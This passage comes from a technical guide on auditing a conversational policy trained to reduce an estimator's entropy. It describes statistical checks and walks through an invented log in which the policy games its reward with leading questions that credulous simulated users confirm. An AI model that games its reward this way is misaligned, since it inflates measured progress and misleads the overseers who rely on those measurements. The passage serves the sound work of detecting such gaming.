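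A run of changes in one direction isn't a violation either. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), an essay on forecasting, points out that only the average has to stay the same. A belief of 10% can fall to 5% ten times out of eleven and rise to 60% the other time, and the average is still 10%. The informal description in He et al., that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a change, is therefore too strict, but their regression avoids the problem by using the size of the changes. The auditor must also include every intent in the log, because the probability of the true intent rises on average in ordinary learning.

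A slope of zero proves even less, because pure belief collapse can pass this test. If a policy starts at 25% on each of four intents and jumps to 97% on one chosen at random, its average belief in each intent stays at 25%. The slope can't be computed at the first question, where all four intents have the same probability, but the auditor can check whether the average belief in any one intent has moved.

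*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a companion test. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible states. For a correct reasoner, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. When the policy above goes from 70% to 97% on C, movement is 0.27² + 3 × 0.09² = 0.10 while uncertainty falls by 0.42, about four times as much. The paper shows that confirmation bias tends to make uncertainty fall more than beliefs move, and that overreaction to new evidence produces the reverse.

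They recommend a total movement of at least 3 before trusting the statistic, which would take 31 such turns here. Large measurement errors inflate movement. Real forecasters in their data moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, so a small gap between the two is normal. The companion test also does not detect a random collapse from equal beliefs.

### Swap the intent behind the same question

This check separates the two shortcuts, belief collapse and leading questions, more clearly than the earlier ones. The auditor takes a question from the log, gives the simulated user a different intent and collects a new reply. With an honest question, the reply depends on the intent and the model's belief changes with the reply. Under belief collapse, the replies change but the model ends up with the same belief. With a leading question, users with different intents mostly give the same reply.

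An auditor can estimate the real gain by repeating the swap, asking the question many times under each intent and counting how often each reply occurs with each intent and overall. The real gain is the average of log₂ [ p(reply | intent) / p(reply) ]. For the leading question with 60% false agreement, this is 0.15 bits, regardless of the estimator's output.

Small samples exaggerate this figure. With four intents and a yes-or-no reply, a question that users answer at random will appear to gain about 0.11 bits from five replies per intent and 0.03 bits from twenty. Simulators also contradict themselves. In two sample games from Auzina and colleagues with the secret word "honeycrisp", the simulated user said yes when asked about red apples like a Granny Smith or a Fuji, and no when asked about red apples such as a Granny Smith, a Gala or a Red Delicious. In another conversation, a simulated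 customer with a vibrating car called it a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again. The auditor therefore also needs several replies under the original intent to see how much they vary when nothing has changed.

Later in a conversation, a new intent may contradict what the user has already said, so the auditor should either test the first question or choose intents that fit the earlier replies.

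### Count yes replies, named guesses and vague prompts

The last check is for trends in the text. For each checkpoint, the auditor counts the share of yes replies, the share of questions that name a specific intent, and the share of vague prompts such as "Anything else?". A language model can label the questions if a person checks a sample. The auditor can also compare the rewards for vague and targeted questions, as Kong and colleagues did, and track the number of questions per conversation and the share that are repeats.

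The average real gain can't exceed the entropy of the split between yes and no replies, which is below 1 bit unless the two are equally common. If 90% of replies are yes, the questions provide at most 0.47 bits on average, so a measured average gain well above that is a strong sign of gaming.

The counts are harder to interpret. A policy has to name its guess eventually, so named guesses matter most when they begin to appear at the start of the conversation. How often the user says yes also depends on the simulator. One of the simulators used by Kong and colleagues tells the user to keep "maybe" rare and to guide the player towards the correct answer. Their improved customer prompt tells the user to offer relevant alternatives when it lacks the information requested, which rewards the policy for asking about the wrong thing.

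A single game can also look alarming, so only a trend over many conversations is good evidence of gaming. In the two honeycrisp games, both models won, but the smaller one received at least 11 yes replies and the larger one only five out of 18.

### A worked audit

The invented log below covers five conversations, each with two questions, in which a policy handles subscription cancellations and is rewarded for reducing entropy. The estimator, a frozen model, assigns 97% probability to whatever the user confirms, and some of the simulated users agree too easily. "Suggests A" means a question such as "You mean A, right?", and gains are in bits.

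| Conversation | True intent | Question | Reply | Belief afterwards | Measured gain | Second estimator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Suggests A | Yes | 97% A | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| 1 | A | Asks to go ahead | Yes | 97% A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | C | Suggests A | Yes | 97% A | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| 2 | C | Asks to go ahead | Yes | 97% A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | Suggests A | Yes | 97% A | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| 3 | A | Asks to go ahead | Yes | 97% A | 0 | 0 |
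| 4 | B | Suggests A | No | 33% each on B, C and D | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 4 | B | Suggests B | Yes | 97% B | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 5 | D | Suggests A | Yes | 97% A | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| 5 | D | Asks to go ahead | Yes | 97% A | 0 | 0 |

An earlier checkpoint acted without asking any questions and got one of these five requests right. The new one gets three right, and the measured gain has risen from zero to 1.76 bits per conversation. The run passes the first check because success rose along with gain.

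All ten questions are yes-or-no questions, and their average gain is 0.88 bits, which is under the one-bit limit. The opening questions alone average 1.48 bits, which would have been enough to end the audit here, but the empty requests to go ahead lower the overall average. The second estimator, a model from a different family, gives an average of 0.79 bits and ranks the turns in the same order because it also assumes that a yes answer is true.

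Checking calibration reveals the problem. The policy ends all five conversations with 97% probability on one intent, but that intent is correct in only three. If the 97% figure were accurate, two or more errors in five conversations would happen less than 1% of the time.

The remaining checks identify the cause. The slope is undefined for the opening questions because every intent starts at 25%, but the average belief in A jumps from 25% to 78%. The auditor then asks "You mean A, right?" to 20 simulated users with each intent. All 20 who want A say yes, and so do 12 of the 20 in each other group. The belief changes when a user says no, which rules out simple collapse, but the replies barely depend on what users want, so the question provides only 0.15 bits of information. Nine of the ten replies in the log are yes, so the average real gain is at most about 0.47 bits, roughly half the estimator's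 figure.

The developer can now give the estimator the measured rate of false agreement and rescore the log. The yes in the first conversation then leaves A with a probability of 36% and earns 0.04 bits instead of 1.76.
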